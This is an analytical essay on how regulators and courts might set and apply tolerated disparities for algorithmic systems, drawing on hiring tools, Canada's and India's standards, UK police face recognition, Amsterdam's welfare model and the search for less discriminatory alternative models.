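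Dividing applicants into more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs ten independent tests at the 5% level on a tool that favours no group, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Stricter tests for each group reduce false alarms but make real disparities harder to find, especially in the smallest groups. Tang and colleagues' method for certifying violations can limit how often an auditor wrongly flags subgroups, so it is better suited to deciding whether to penalise than whether to investigate further.

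### Four legal effects of a tolerance

A threshold such as five points means little until the law attaches a consequence to it. It can trigger an inquiry, shift the burden of proof, provide a safe harbour or set a hard limit. The hiring tool's legal position under a five-point tolerance depends on which of these the regulator intends.

| Legal effect | Consequence | Suitable evidence | Result for the hiring tool |
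|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for inquiry | Above the tolerance, the company must investigate or answer questions | A measured gap above the tolerance | Inquiry, because the gap is 7.5 points |
| Shift in the burden of proof | Above the tolerance, the company must justify the disparity | A gap that is above the tolerance and unlikely to be chance | The employer must justify it, because z is 2.7 |
| Safe harbour | Below the tolerance, the company is protected from some or all enforcement | An interval entirely within the tolerance | No protection, because the interval reaches 12.7 points |
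| Hard limit | Above the tolerance, the company must change or withdraw the system, whatever its reasons | An interval entirely above the tolerance | No breach proved, because the interval starts at 2.3 points |

The federal agencies used the four-fifths rule mainly to decide when to inquire further, and exceeding Colorado's five-point limit would also lead only to more testing. A false alarm therefore does little harm, so even the small employer's 7.5-point gap, though weak evidence, is a good reason to check whether the tool penalises something irrelevant.

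Shifting the burden of proof has larger consequences, because justifying a selection method can require an expensive study. In Title VII cases, courts have often shifted the burden to the employer once the claimant has tied a disparity of two or three standard deviations to a particular practice. If courts also required the disparity to be a minimum size, large employers would not have to defend a one-point gap, but the requirement would also have ended the Boston police officers' case.

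A safe harbour gives companies certainty and a reason to test. But they may reduce a disparity only to the limit, even when they could easily reduce it further. A safe harbour also cannot excuse intentional discrimination, which can be unlawful even if it affects one person. In the EU, a regulator could promise not to act on disparities below a certain figure, but after *CHEZ* a court could still find a smaller disparity unlawful. Colorado's statute takes a narrower approach. It requires rules that let insurers use data and models that the Division has already assessed and found not to be unfairly discriminatory. That protection would depend on a review of the particular system, not on the size of the disparity alone.

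Although a hard limit is the easiest rule to understand, it is also the hardest to defend, because it would prohibit a valid test with a large disparity even if no better test existed. It would also give employers the strongest incentive to equalise results by any available means. Colorado's variable test would work much like a hard limit with a tolerance of zero, because any change in a coefficient requires a remedy and the insurer has no opportunity to justify the variable. The statute softens the consequences by requiring that insurers have a reasonable period to fix their models. It also keeps the information they give the Division confidential and prevents customers who sue from using it as evidence, which gives insurers less to fear from reporting a bad result.

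## Should the tolerated disparity depend on the level of risk?

The same disparity does much more damage in some uses than in others, so a single tolerance would be too strict for some systems and too loose for others. Suppose a fraud detection system screens 100,000 honest people in group B, and its false positive rate is one percentage point higher for them than for group A. That gap produces 1,000 extra errors. In a system that selects adverts, the same gap would mean that 1,000 people see something irrelevant. If the system stops benefits or identifies suspects, 1,000 people may miss a rent payment or face arrest.

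### A simple rule

The extra harm from a gap depends on how many people it reaches, how much each error hurts and how hard the error is to undo:

Extra harm = N × g × S × R

Here N is the number of people in the worse-off group who could suffer the error, g is the gap in error rates, S is the severity of one error, and R is a multiplier that rises with irreversibility. If a regulator decides that it will leave at most an amount B of extra harm uninvestigated, the tolerance follows:

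Tolerance = B / (N × S × R)

The table uses invented scores, with N at 100,000 and B at 10,000 units of harm.

| Error | Severity | Irreversibility | Tolerance | Extra errors at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant advert | 0.1 | 1 | 100 points (no real limit) | 100,000 |
| Unnecessary identity check | 1 | 1 | 10 points | 10,000 |
| Benefit stopped, then restored on appeal | 10 | 2 | 0.5 points | 500 |
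| Wrongful arrest | 100 | 5 | 0.02 points | 20 |

Only N can simply be counted. Evidence can inform the scores for severity and irreversibility, such as data on how long appeals take or how many people fall into arrears. But it cannot prove that an arrest is 100 times as bad as an identity check. B is a political choice about how much unequal harm to allow, and halving it halves every tolerance.

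Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, complains that many risk managers rely on checklists and colour-coded charts that contain no real measurements. He prefers explicit acceptance criteria, such as allowing at most a 40% probability that someone could identify a person in a dataset. An explicit number is easier to criticise than a colour on a chart, but choosing 40% is still a judgement. A regulator that used the formula above would need to publish its scores and the reasons for them.

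The most awkward part of the rule is that it allows a larger disparity when a system affects fewer people. If the arrest system covered only 1,000 people, the tolerance would rise to two percentage points. The number of extra arrests would still be 20, but each person's extra risk would be 100 times higher. A supplier could also gain a looser tolerance by presenting one national system as 100 local ones. The regulator could prevent this by counting everyone the system affects across all its customers. It could also limit each person's extra risk by setting a maximum gap for each kind of error, however few people face it.

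The strictest tolerances are also the hardest to check. If the true rate of wrongful arrest were 0.1% in both groups, an auditor would need about 135,000 people in each group to estimate the difference between their rates to within 0.02 percentage points at 90% confidence. That is more people than the system in the table covers. For the most severe uses, a numerical tolerance therefore can't replace other safeguards, such as independent checks before anyone acts on a result. Severe uses also need a cap on each group's error rate, because a system can make many errors even when the rates are equal.

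### Canada varies the procedure

Canada assigns every federal automated decision system to one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* imposes more safeguards as the level rises. In its April 2023 version, the main differences are these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effects | Little or none, brief and reversible | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | Very high, perpetual and irreversible |
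| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The directive requires departments to develop processes for testing the data and the model for "unintended biases" before launch. This duty is the same at every risk level, and the directive doesn't specify a metric or a tolerance. The government has since amended the directive, and Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for older systems to comply. Testing remains a baseline duty in the current guidance. Canada therefore varies the procedure with the level of risk but lets each department decide how much disparity to tolerate.

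The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, describes the questionnaire that determines the level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system has a risk score of 130, which is 77% of the maximum and puts it in Level IV. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 110.5, or 65%, and it moves down to Level III, where it no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

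The weights also reflect value judgements. Questions about the type of decision and its impact carry 60 of the 169 points, while questions about data carry 55. A system that scored the maximum on the decision and its impact but zero on everything else would reach only 36%, which is Level II. No real system would score zero elsewhere, but the example shows that a decision with grave consequences can receive a lower level because the technology is simple.

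Departments that do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it cannot confirm. For risk questions, it can understate the risk, because a department that never checked for a danger can receive a lower risk level than one that found it.

### India varies the number, in principle

India's standard comes closer to a tiered tolerance. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government body that sets technical standards for telecoms, introduced it on 7 July 2023, OpenGov Asia reported. The standard is voluntary and can also apply to systems outside telecoms.

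An assessor first uses a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias as high, medium or low, then chooses metrics and thresholds, and finally tests the system against them. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, explain that the risk rating helps to determine the "acceptable risk thresholds" and the amount of test data. The tolerated disparity can therefore shrink as the risk rises. But the standard lets the assessor set thresholds for each use, so two companies with similar systems could end up with different ones.

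It is also unclear what the risk rating should measure. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a software tool for applying the standard. In the tool, a high rating means that a model is easy to manipulate and has very different error rates across groups, and a very low rating means that its developers have reduced bias at every stage. The rating therefore mainly measures how likely a system is to be biased. A carefully built arrest system could get a lower rating than a carelessly built advert system, even though the arrest system's errors would do far more harm. It would make more sense to base the tolerated disparity on the severity of harm and the amount of testing on the likelihood of bias.

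The standard combines several metrics into a Bias Index for each protected characteristic, then combines the indices into a single Fairness Score, where 1 is best. The score is one minus the root mean square of the indices (the square root of the average of their squares). It is a poor basis for a tolerance because testing more characteristics can raise it without reducing any bias. If a system has an index of 0.3 for race and the assessor tests nothing else, its score is 0.70. If the assessor also tests three characteristics for which the index is zero, the score rises to 0.85, although the index for race is still 0.3.

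The Bias Index also depends on the reference point used. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as a comparison with ideal values, but in demonstrating the *Nishpaksh* tool, Prakash and colleagues calculate it as the distance from a "baseline fair model" trained on the COMPAS data. In their published results, that baseline has larger gaps on all five metrics than the model labelled racially biased, including a gap in selection rates of 18.7 percentage points against 10.6. Applying their formula to these figures gives the "biased" model an index of 0.20 and the baseline a perfect zero. Measuring both from parity reverses the ranking, with 0.18 for the "biased" model and 0.38 for the baseline.

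Industry groups objected to other features of the draft. BSA (2023), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Workday, wanted the standard to cover only high-risk uses, called its scoring too prescriptive and preferred self-assessment to outside audits. nasscom (2023), which represents Indian technology companies, supported uniform metrics but argued that fairness differs between sectors. It recommended testing the draft with each sector's regulators. Such testing would be a sensible way to set the severity scores that a tiered tolerance needs.

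The standard has no formal certification system yet. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) mentions proposals for university laboratories to act as independent assessors, but describes them as early-stage. The standard also covers only data in tables and models that learn from labelled examples. It does not yet cover images, so it can't be used for face recognition, the technology with the best measurements of group differences.

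### Face recognition and the police cut-off

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, and the software returns photographs whose similarity score exceeds a cut-off. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

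The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's algorithm in a study released in December 2025. It measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return somebody even though the person in the picture is not in the database. At a lower cut-off, the results were:

| People in the pictures | False positive rate | Wrong results per 1,000 such searches | Compared with white people |
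|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 | 1 |
| Asian | 4% | 40 | About 100 times |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 | About 140 times |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 | About 10 times |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 | About 250 times |

Tolerances from other fields would miss much of this. The gap between Asian and white people is just under four percentage points, which is within the five-point limit in Colorado's draft for insurers. If an auditor applied the four-fifths rule to the share of searches without a false match, even the result for Black women would pass, with a ratio of 0.90. The average for Black people also hides most of the problem, because the rate for Black women is about 25 times the rate for Black men.

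Raising the cut-off reduces false matches for everyone and can shrink the gap between groups. In an earlier NPL test of NeoFace, a system that scans passing crowds, the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at a cut-off of 0.6 or above. At lower cut-offs, Black people received more false matches. ID Tech Wire points out that this 2023 study covered only one product. The police page *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* says the forces involved wanted their own tests because they needed to know how the algorithm performed in their operating conditions, although American results had already shown that it was good.

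A higher cut-off also loses some correct matches. Police leaders learned of the bias in the national database in September 2024, according to DESIblitz. They raised the cut-off but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the forces objected because the more accurate setting produced fewer potential suspects. According to police documents, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14% under the higher cut-off.

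That sharp fall does not show how many offenders the police would have missed, because a higher cut-off removes wrong matches as well as right ones. The relevant figure is the number of correct identifications lost for each false one avoided. If the tolerated disparity shrank as severity rose, police would have had to produce that figure before returning to the lower cut-off.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. How reassuring this is depends on the size of the test. If a laboratory ran 1,000 searches for a group and found no false matches, the actual false match rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, more than seven times the rate the NPL found for white people on the old system. An equivalence test would be more informative because it checks whether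 the difference between groups is within a set limit.

Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported that the Home Office also asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use the technology. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and not evidence, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match. Some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures of several faces.

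These findings weaken the case for relying on human review in the highest tiers, as Canada does. An officer who checks a match properly can stop a false match from leading to an arrest, but if officers treat the match as proof, a disparity in false matches can lead to a disparity in arrests.

In the United States, NIST found similar differences in 2019 when it tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. Some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. In database searches, African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched. NIST still tests algorithms and publishes error rates by group, which lets buyers compare products, but it does not set a maximum acceptable difference, either in general or for a particular use.

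That decision has to depend on the use, because the same technology can have very different consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a retailer whose system wrongly flagged customers as troublemakers. Staff then confronted or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. In another case, a grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail because of a false match. A single tolerance for "face recognition" would treat these uses the same as unlocking a phone.

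### Amsterdam's Smart Check

It is much harder to know whether a system's results are correct in welfare fraud detection than in face recognition, where a laboratory can photograph volunteers whose identities it knows. A welfare office learns whether an application was improper only if someone investigates it, and past investigations may have focused on some groups more than others.

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system despite this difficulty. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to help decide which new welfare applications needed investigation, a choice caseworkers had previously made. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, according to a June 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city deliberately left out nationality and sex.

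The team compared error rates across groups and found that an early version of the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, which suggests that some of the 15 facts acted as proxies. The team then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counts when the model learns. This largely closed the gap on the historical data.

When the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias shifted, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. Reweighting can balance a model's errors on past cases, but it can't guarantee the same balance among new applicants, whose circumstances may differ. The pilot also did not show that the model chose whom to investigate better than caseworkers did. The city ended the project that November. An advisory council representing welfare recipients had opposed it from early on.

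A tolerance would not have easily settled the matter. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants of either sex, chance alone could produce a gap of about three percentage points between women and men, in either direction. That is six times the half-point tolerance that the earlier table gives for stopping a benefit. Being flagged led only to an investigation, so a looser tolerance might be appropriate, but how much looser depends on how intrusive the investigation is and whether payments stop during it.

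The decision to stop was easier because the model had so little benefit. If it had found many more errors than caseworkers did, the city would have had to decide how much unequal suspicion to accept for that improvement. The rule above can't be used to make that trade-off because it covers only harm. Police faced a choice closer to this trade-off when they weighed a biased cut-off against the loss of leads.

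### Is any amount of discrimination acceptable?

The main objection to tiers is that discrimination law does not recognise an acceptable amount of discrimination. After *CHEZ*, even a minor disadvantage can be unlawful in the EU. On this view, a looser tolerance for "low-risk" uses would allow companies to harm people as long as the harm was small.

The advert row in the earlier table is an example of this danger. The formula sets no effective limit for adverts because one irrelevant advert hardly matters. But suppose a system shows job adverts to 30% of suitable men and 22.5% of suitable women. Each woman who misses one advert loses very little, but if this happens with thousands of adverts, women hear about far fewer jobs. US authorities brought a case over a similar problem in Facebook's delivery of housing adverts, which was settled in 2022. A regulator therefore has to judge severity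 by what people lose over time, and "advertising" is too broad a category for a single score.

Supporters of tiers can reply that regulators should use a tolerance only to decide when to investigate, while courts decide what is lawful. Almost every system has some gap between groups, and no regulator can investigate every gap. Without a published tolerance, officials still choose which gaps to pursue, but outsiders cannot see or challenge how they choose. Equality bodies, the public agencies that help people enforce discrimination law, would benefit from clearer rules. Equinet's guide for these bodies in Europe, *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), lists ambiguous thresholds among their open challenges.

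This reply is persuasive only if exceeding the tolerance triggers an inquiry and staying within it is never a safe harbour. Companies will be tempted to treat any published number as permission, so the rules should state that a gap below it can still be unlawful. A credible complaint should also be enough to start an investigation, whatever the measured gap.

Low-risk systems also need testing. BSA's proposal to confine the Indian standard to high-risk uses would save companies money, but nobody would then have the figures to show that a use was in the wrong tier. Canada's approach is better in this respect because it requires testing at every level. A regulator could do the same while varying the tolerated disparity by risk, and could ask for simpler tests and less frequent reports in the lower tiers.

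Someone other than the system's operator also has to see the results. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police leaders had known for more than a year. They had measurements of the bias and a setting that reduced it, and they decided on their own that the extra leads mattered more than reducing the bias. A published tolerance, with a duty to report any breach, would have brought the regulator into that decision in 2024.

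## When can a measured disparity be justified?

A disparity above the tolerance is seldom enough to make a system unlawful, because the organisation may be able to justify the disparity. The US test of business necessity and the EU test of objective justification both depend partly on whether a less harmful method would serve the same purpose. When the method is a model, a developer can partly answer that question by experiment.

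A less discriminatory alternative is another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The employer has evidence that 83% of the people the hiring tool advances are qualified. That evidence does not show that the tool has to advance 30% of group A and only 22.5% of group B.

In *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and vendors described how US lenders test for discrimination. One lender compares the default rates its model predicts for each racial group with the group's past rates. If the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the past gap, the lender considers the disparity justified. This comparison shows whether the model exaggerates the difference in risk, but not whether another model would predict defaults just as well and approve more Black applicants.

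### Necessity and proportionality

The EU's Court of Justice set out the test for employers in *Bilka* (1986), where a German department store excluded most part-time workers, who were mainly women, from its pension scheme. To be justified, the store's policy had to meet a real business need and be appropriate and necessary for meeting it. A practice is not necessary if a less harmful one would work as well. In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in a Roma district, the Court told the Bulgarian judge to check whether the company could prevent tampering in other ways, as other electricity companies reportedly did.

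Under EU law, the judge must also ask whether the harm is out of proportion to the aim, even if no other measure would be as effective. An employer using the best available tool could therefore lose a case if the tool's disparity were large and its benefit small. Title VII has no such step, so a practice that meets the business necessity test is lawful unless the claimant finds an alternative.

The two systems also treat cost differently. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. US authorities have wavered. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the housing department said in 2020 that a less discriminatory alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some extra cost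 would not rule out an alternative.

### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

The hiring tool makes 340 mistakes on 1,200 applicants. A second tool could make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. Suppose it also advances 330 applicants, 275 of them qualified, but takes 220 from group A and 110 from group B. Its accuracy would also be 71.7%, but its impact ratio would be 1 instead of 0.75.

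Many models can predict about equally well while making different decisions about individuals and groups, which researchers call model multiplicity. The differences can come from the choice of inputs, the way a developer fills gaps in the data, or the random numbers used to start training. Developers who look only at accuracy have no reason to prefer a model with a smaller disparity, and may never notice that such a model exists.

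*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. It adds that the reduction may be small, especially if the original model makes few errors, because an equally accurate model makes the same number of errors on a different set of cases.

A perfect hiring tool would advance 50% of group A and 40% of group B. Also advancing 40 unqualified people from group B would equalise those rates with the least loss of accuracy, leaving it at 96.7%. Equal selection rates are therefore mathematically possible at any accuracy up to 96.7%, and the hiring tool is 25 points below that limit. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove a general version of this result in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* and conclude that the limit rarely matters in practice. An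 employer therefore cannot defend a mediocre model by saying that fairness and accuracy always conflict. But the proof does not show that anyone can build a better model from the information in a job application.

### A search, step by step

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool has 24,000 past applications that played no part in training, and knows which applicants were qualified. It could search for an alternative as follows:

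1. Fix the performance loss allowed. The vendor decides that an alternative may lose at most one percentage point of accuracy and must still advance 27.5% of all applicants. Without the second condition, a model could shrink the gap by advancing more people than the employer can interview.
2. Train candidates. The vendor changes the inputs, the training method and the random starting point.
3. Measure accuracy and disparity. It tests every candidate on the first 12,000 applications.
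4. Confirm the result. It tests the two most promising candidates, alongside the current tool, on the other 12,000.

The results below are invented.

| Model | Accuracy in the search | Impact ratio in the search | Accuracy on new data | Impact ratio on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 71.7% | 0.75 | 71.5% | 0.76 |
| New random starting point | 71.8% | 0.78 | Not tested | Not tested |
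| Career breaks removed | 71.3% | 0.83 | 71.1% | 0.82 |
| Penalty for the gap during training | 70.8% | 0.91 | 70.1% | 0.85 |
| All employment history removed | 69.2% | 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested |

The model without employment history has the best ratio but loses 2.5 points of accuracy, so the vendor rejects it. The model trained with a penalty looks best among the rest, but on new data it loses 1.4 points of accuracy and much of its advantage disappears. Some of that decline is normal, because the smallest of many measured gaps is usually small partly by luck. Removing career breaks lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points on new data and raises the ratio to 0.82. If the employer interviewed 330 of its 1,200 applicants, this change would raise the number interviewed from group B from 90 to 96.

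With 12,000 applications, chance can easily move a measured accuracy by 0.8 points, which is nearly the whole loss allowed. The vendor can measure the difference in accuracy between the two models more precisely by running both on the same applicants. If the models give different decisions for about 5% of them, the uncertainty in that difference is about 0.4 points.

The vendor should also measure the gap for every protected group, because a change that helps one group can hurt another. A model that halves the gap for women but doubles it for older applicants is not clearly less discriminatory. One engineer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that lenders have to watch a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups, and that it is hard to reduce all the disparities at once.

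### What searches have found

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses optimisation instead of trial and error to find alternative models. The software searches for the linear model, a weighted sum of an applicant's details, with the smallest gap in false negative rates between groups. In lending, a false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The alternative's false negative and false positive rates must both be no higher than the original model's, a stricter condition than equal accuracy. When the original was a more complex type of model, the researchers allowed these rates to be up to half a percentage point higher.

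The team ran 18 audits on three datasets, covering American credit applications, German loans and census incomes, and found an alternative model every time. In one audit, the original credit model's rate of wrongful refusals was 13.9 percentage points higher for people with little credit history than for others. The alternative cut the gap to 3.3 points, and on new data it cut the gap from 10.2 points to 2.3.

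The gap shrank on new data in 15 of the 18 audits, but the limits on errors held much less reliably. According to the published figures, only two of the alternatives had a smaller gap on new data without a rise in either error rate. In the credit example, both error rates rose by about one point, which many lenders might accept. In one of the German audits, the alternative approved 62% of the people who would default, compared with 34% for the original. That dataset has only 1,000 loans, and the software searched 200 of them. The study is good evidence that developers can often reduce disparities, but weaker evidence that they can do so without raising error rates.

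Optimisation can also show that no alternative exists. In 14 of the audits, the software proved within an hour that no linear model could have a smaller gap on the same data under the same limits. A lender could show such a proof to a regulator, but it would not rule out a better model of another type or one with different inputs.

Simply retraining a model can also reduce the disparity. Laufer and colleagues trained thousands of models on census data, repeatedly drew 100 of them at random and picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates each time. On new data, the gap was smaller for the chosen models than for the average model by 4.5 points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and about 0.6 to 1 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. The chosen random forests also performed slightly better than average, while the chosen logistic regression models performed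 worse. On the German loans, no reduction was statistically significant.

In the same experiment, the model with the smallest gap in the search also had the smallest gap on new data between 30% and 73% of the time for the census data, and less than 2% of the time for the German loans. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to have been less discriminatory. Black, Koepke and colleagues would let a court treat a rejected alternative as evidence against the company. That seems fair only if the company could have seen that the alternative was less discriminatory when it made the choice.

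A claimant who already has the results can also make an alternative look better than it is. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that selects everyone in the company's old data who turned out well and everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity among the new applicants, but is useless for deciding about anyone else. They conclude that courts cannot define an alternative by measured results alone, and must also ask whether the company could reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory in future use. They would judge whether the company did something wrong using the data it had before launch, though a court might use all the data to choose a better model for the future.

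### How much performance may an alternative lose?

Whether a search finds an acceptable alternative model can depend on how much performance loss is allowed. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three limits that recur among financial institutions. An alternative may qualify if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, falls within the current model's confidence interval, or is better than that of an earlier version the institution used.

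A confidence interval is a poor limit on the loss of accuracy a company must accept, because its width depends on the amount of test data. For a model as accurate as the hiring tool, the 95% interval extends 2.5 points either way with 1,200 test cases, but less than 0.1 points with a million. A small lender would therefore have to accept losses that a large one could refuse, even though the large lender's model affects more people.

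Many lenders will not accept any loss in a model's performance to reduce a disparity. A former regulator told Black, Bogen and colleagues that several were "0 change" companies. A vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure of performance because the current model scored 0.50. The same vendor pointed out that this is inconsistent, because lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, yet reject a smaller loss that would reduce a disparity. A regulator could therefore ask how much loss a company already tolerates for other reasons and expect it to accept at least as much to reduce a disparity.

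A lender could define performance so narrowly that only its current model qualifies. Black, Koepke and colleagues would therefore require companies to justify their choice of performance measure as part of showing business necessity.

### Which corrections are lawful?

Not every way of reducing a disparity is lawful. The main legal distinction is between changing a rule for everyone and applying different rules to different groups. If the employer removes career breaks from the hiring tool, two applicants with the same record still get the same score. But if it requires a score of 60 from group A and 57 from group B, an applicant who scores 58 passes only if they belong to group B.

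The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid the second approach in employment tests when the groups are defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even if the adjusted scores would predict performance better. It does not cover lowering the cut-off to 57 for everyone, though the employer would then have more people to interview.

| Correction | United States | European Union |
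|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace an input for everyone | Generally lawful, though the motive could be challenged | Generally lawful |
| Train several models and choose the one with the smallest gap | Probably lawful before use, but disputed | Probably lawful, subject to data protection rules |
| Penalise the gap during training | Less certain, because the training uses group data | Less certain, and subject to data protection rules |
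| Use separate cut-offs by race or sex | Forbidden in employment tests | Direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action |

The uncertain cases involve developers who know people's groups but build a model that does not use this information. Many US lenders consider even this risky. According to Black, Bogen and colleagues, lenders often keep race data from the people who build models and give it only to a separate testing team. Some engineers learn only that their model failed and have to guess what to change. One lender gives its modellers a tool that reports disparities without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it, in case repeated tests become an indirect way of using race. Other lenders use group data only to compare finished models.

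Adding a penalty for disparity during training deserves more scrutiny than choosing between finished models. The trained model applies one formula to everyone, but that formula could raise scores for an irrelevant detail simply because it is common in group B. The detail would then act as a proxy for group membership, in the group's favour. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the model use only inputs with a plausible connection to the job.

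The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion treats race-neutral changes as discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. The Office also rejects the EEOC's guidelines on affirmative action. Those guidelines let employers adopt goals and timetables that take account of race or sex when their own analysis reveals an actual or likely adverse impact, even without proof that they have broken the law. The Office concludes that this violates Title VII and the Constitution. The Supreme Court allowed some voluntary plans in *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987) and has not overruled either decision, but neither plan adjusted test scores.

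EU law leaves more room for what it calls positive action, meaning measures that compensate for a group's existing disadvantages. It permits member states to adopt such measures but does not require them to, so a company would need to check its national law. The leading cases concern sex:

- *Kalanke* (1995): the Court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented.
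- *Marschall* (1997): it accepted a similar preference because the rule let reasons specific to a male candidate outweigh it.
- *Badeck* (2000): it accepted a rule guaranteeing interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented.
- *Abrahamsson* (2000): it rejected a Swedish rule that could prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man.

A tool that automatically set a lower cut-off for women when deciding whom to hire would probably be unlawful under *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson*. *Badeck* is more permissive when the tool only decides whom to interview, provided that everyone it adds to the interview list is qualified.

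### Who must search, and how far?

US law has never settled who must show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody*, the Supreme Court said it was up to the claimant to show an alternative, and Congress wrote that approach into Title VII in 1991. But the Uniform Guidelines of 1978 call for employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test, and a federal appeals court held in *EEOC v. Dial* (2006) that this search was part of proving business necessity.

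Black, Koepke and colleagues want to build on that second line of authority. Under their proposal, a company whose model had a disparate impact would have to show that it had made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using the model. If the company showed this, the claimant could still win by producing an alternative that the company had missed. Their main argument is that the company has the data, staff and code for the search, which a rejected applicant usually lacks. The company also already trains many models in pursuit of accuracy, so measuring each one's disparity adds little work.

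Black, Koepke and colleagues give the example of Upstart, an online lender that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones, then tried different combinations of the model's inputs and different training settings. They describe this search as successful, although it covered only part of the development process.

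The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view, that the claimant must identify an equally effective alternative. It reasons that refusing an alternative with no downside suggests a hidden intent to discriminate, whereas refusing one with drawbacks has an innocent explanation. That reasoning holds if disparate impact is only a way of detecting intent. But the requirement works badly for software, because a company that never looked for an alternative has not refused one, and the claimant may be unable to build one without the company's data.

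Companies also have a more practical objection: the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, even for a company with complete information, but that such a company could efficiently find a model that comes very close. If the law counts only significant improvements, the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak excuse.

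Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop. Suppose a developer keeps retraining a model in the same way with different random choices. After t models, there is a limit on the probability that the next one will have a smaller measured gap than the best so far:

Limit = 1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here α is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. With α set at 5%, the limit is 44% after 10 models, 7.4% after 100 and 1% after 1,000. If the best model so far has a gap of five percentage points, the next one can reduce it by at most five points. After 1,000 models, the expected gain from another is therefore at most 1% of five points, or 0.05 points. The developer stops when the expected gain no longer justifies the cost of training, and can show the calculation to a court.

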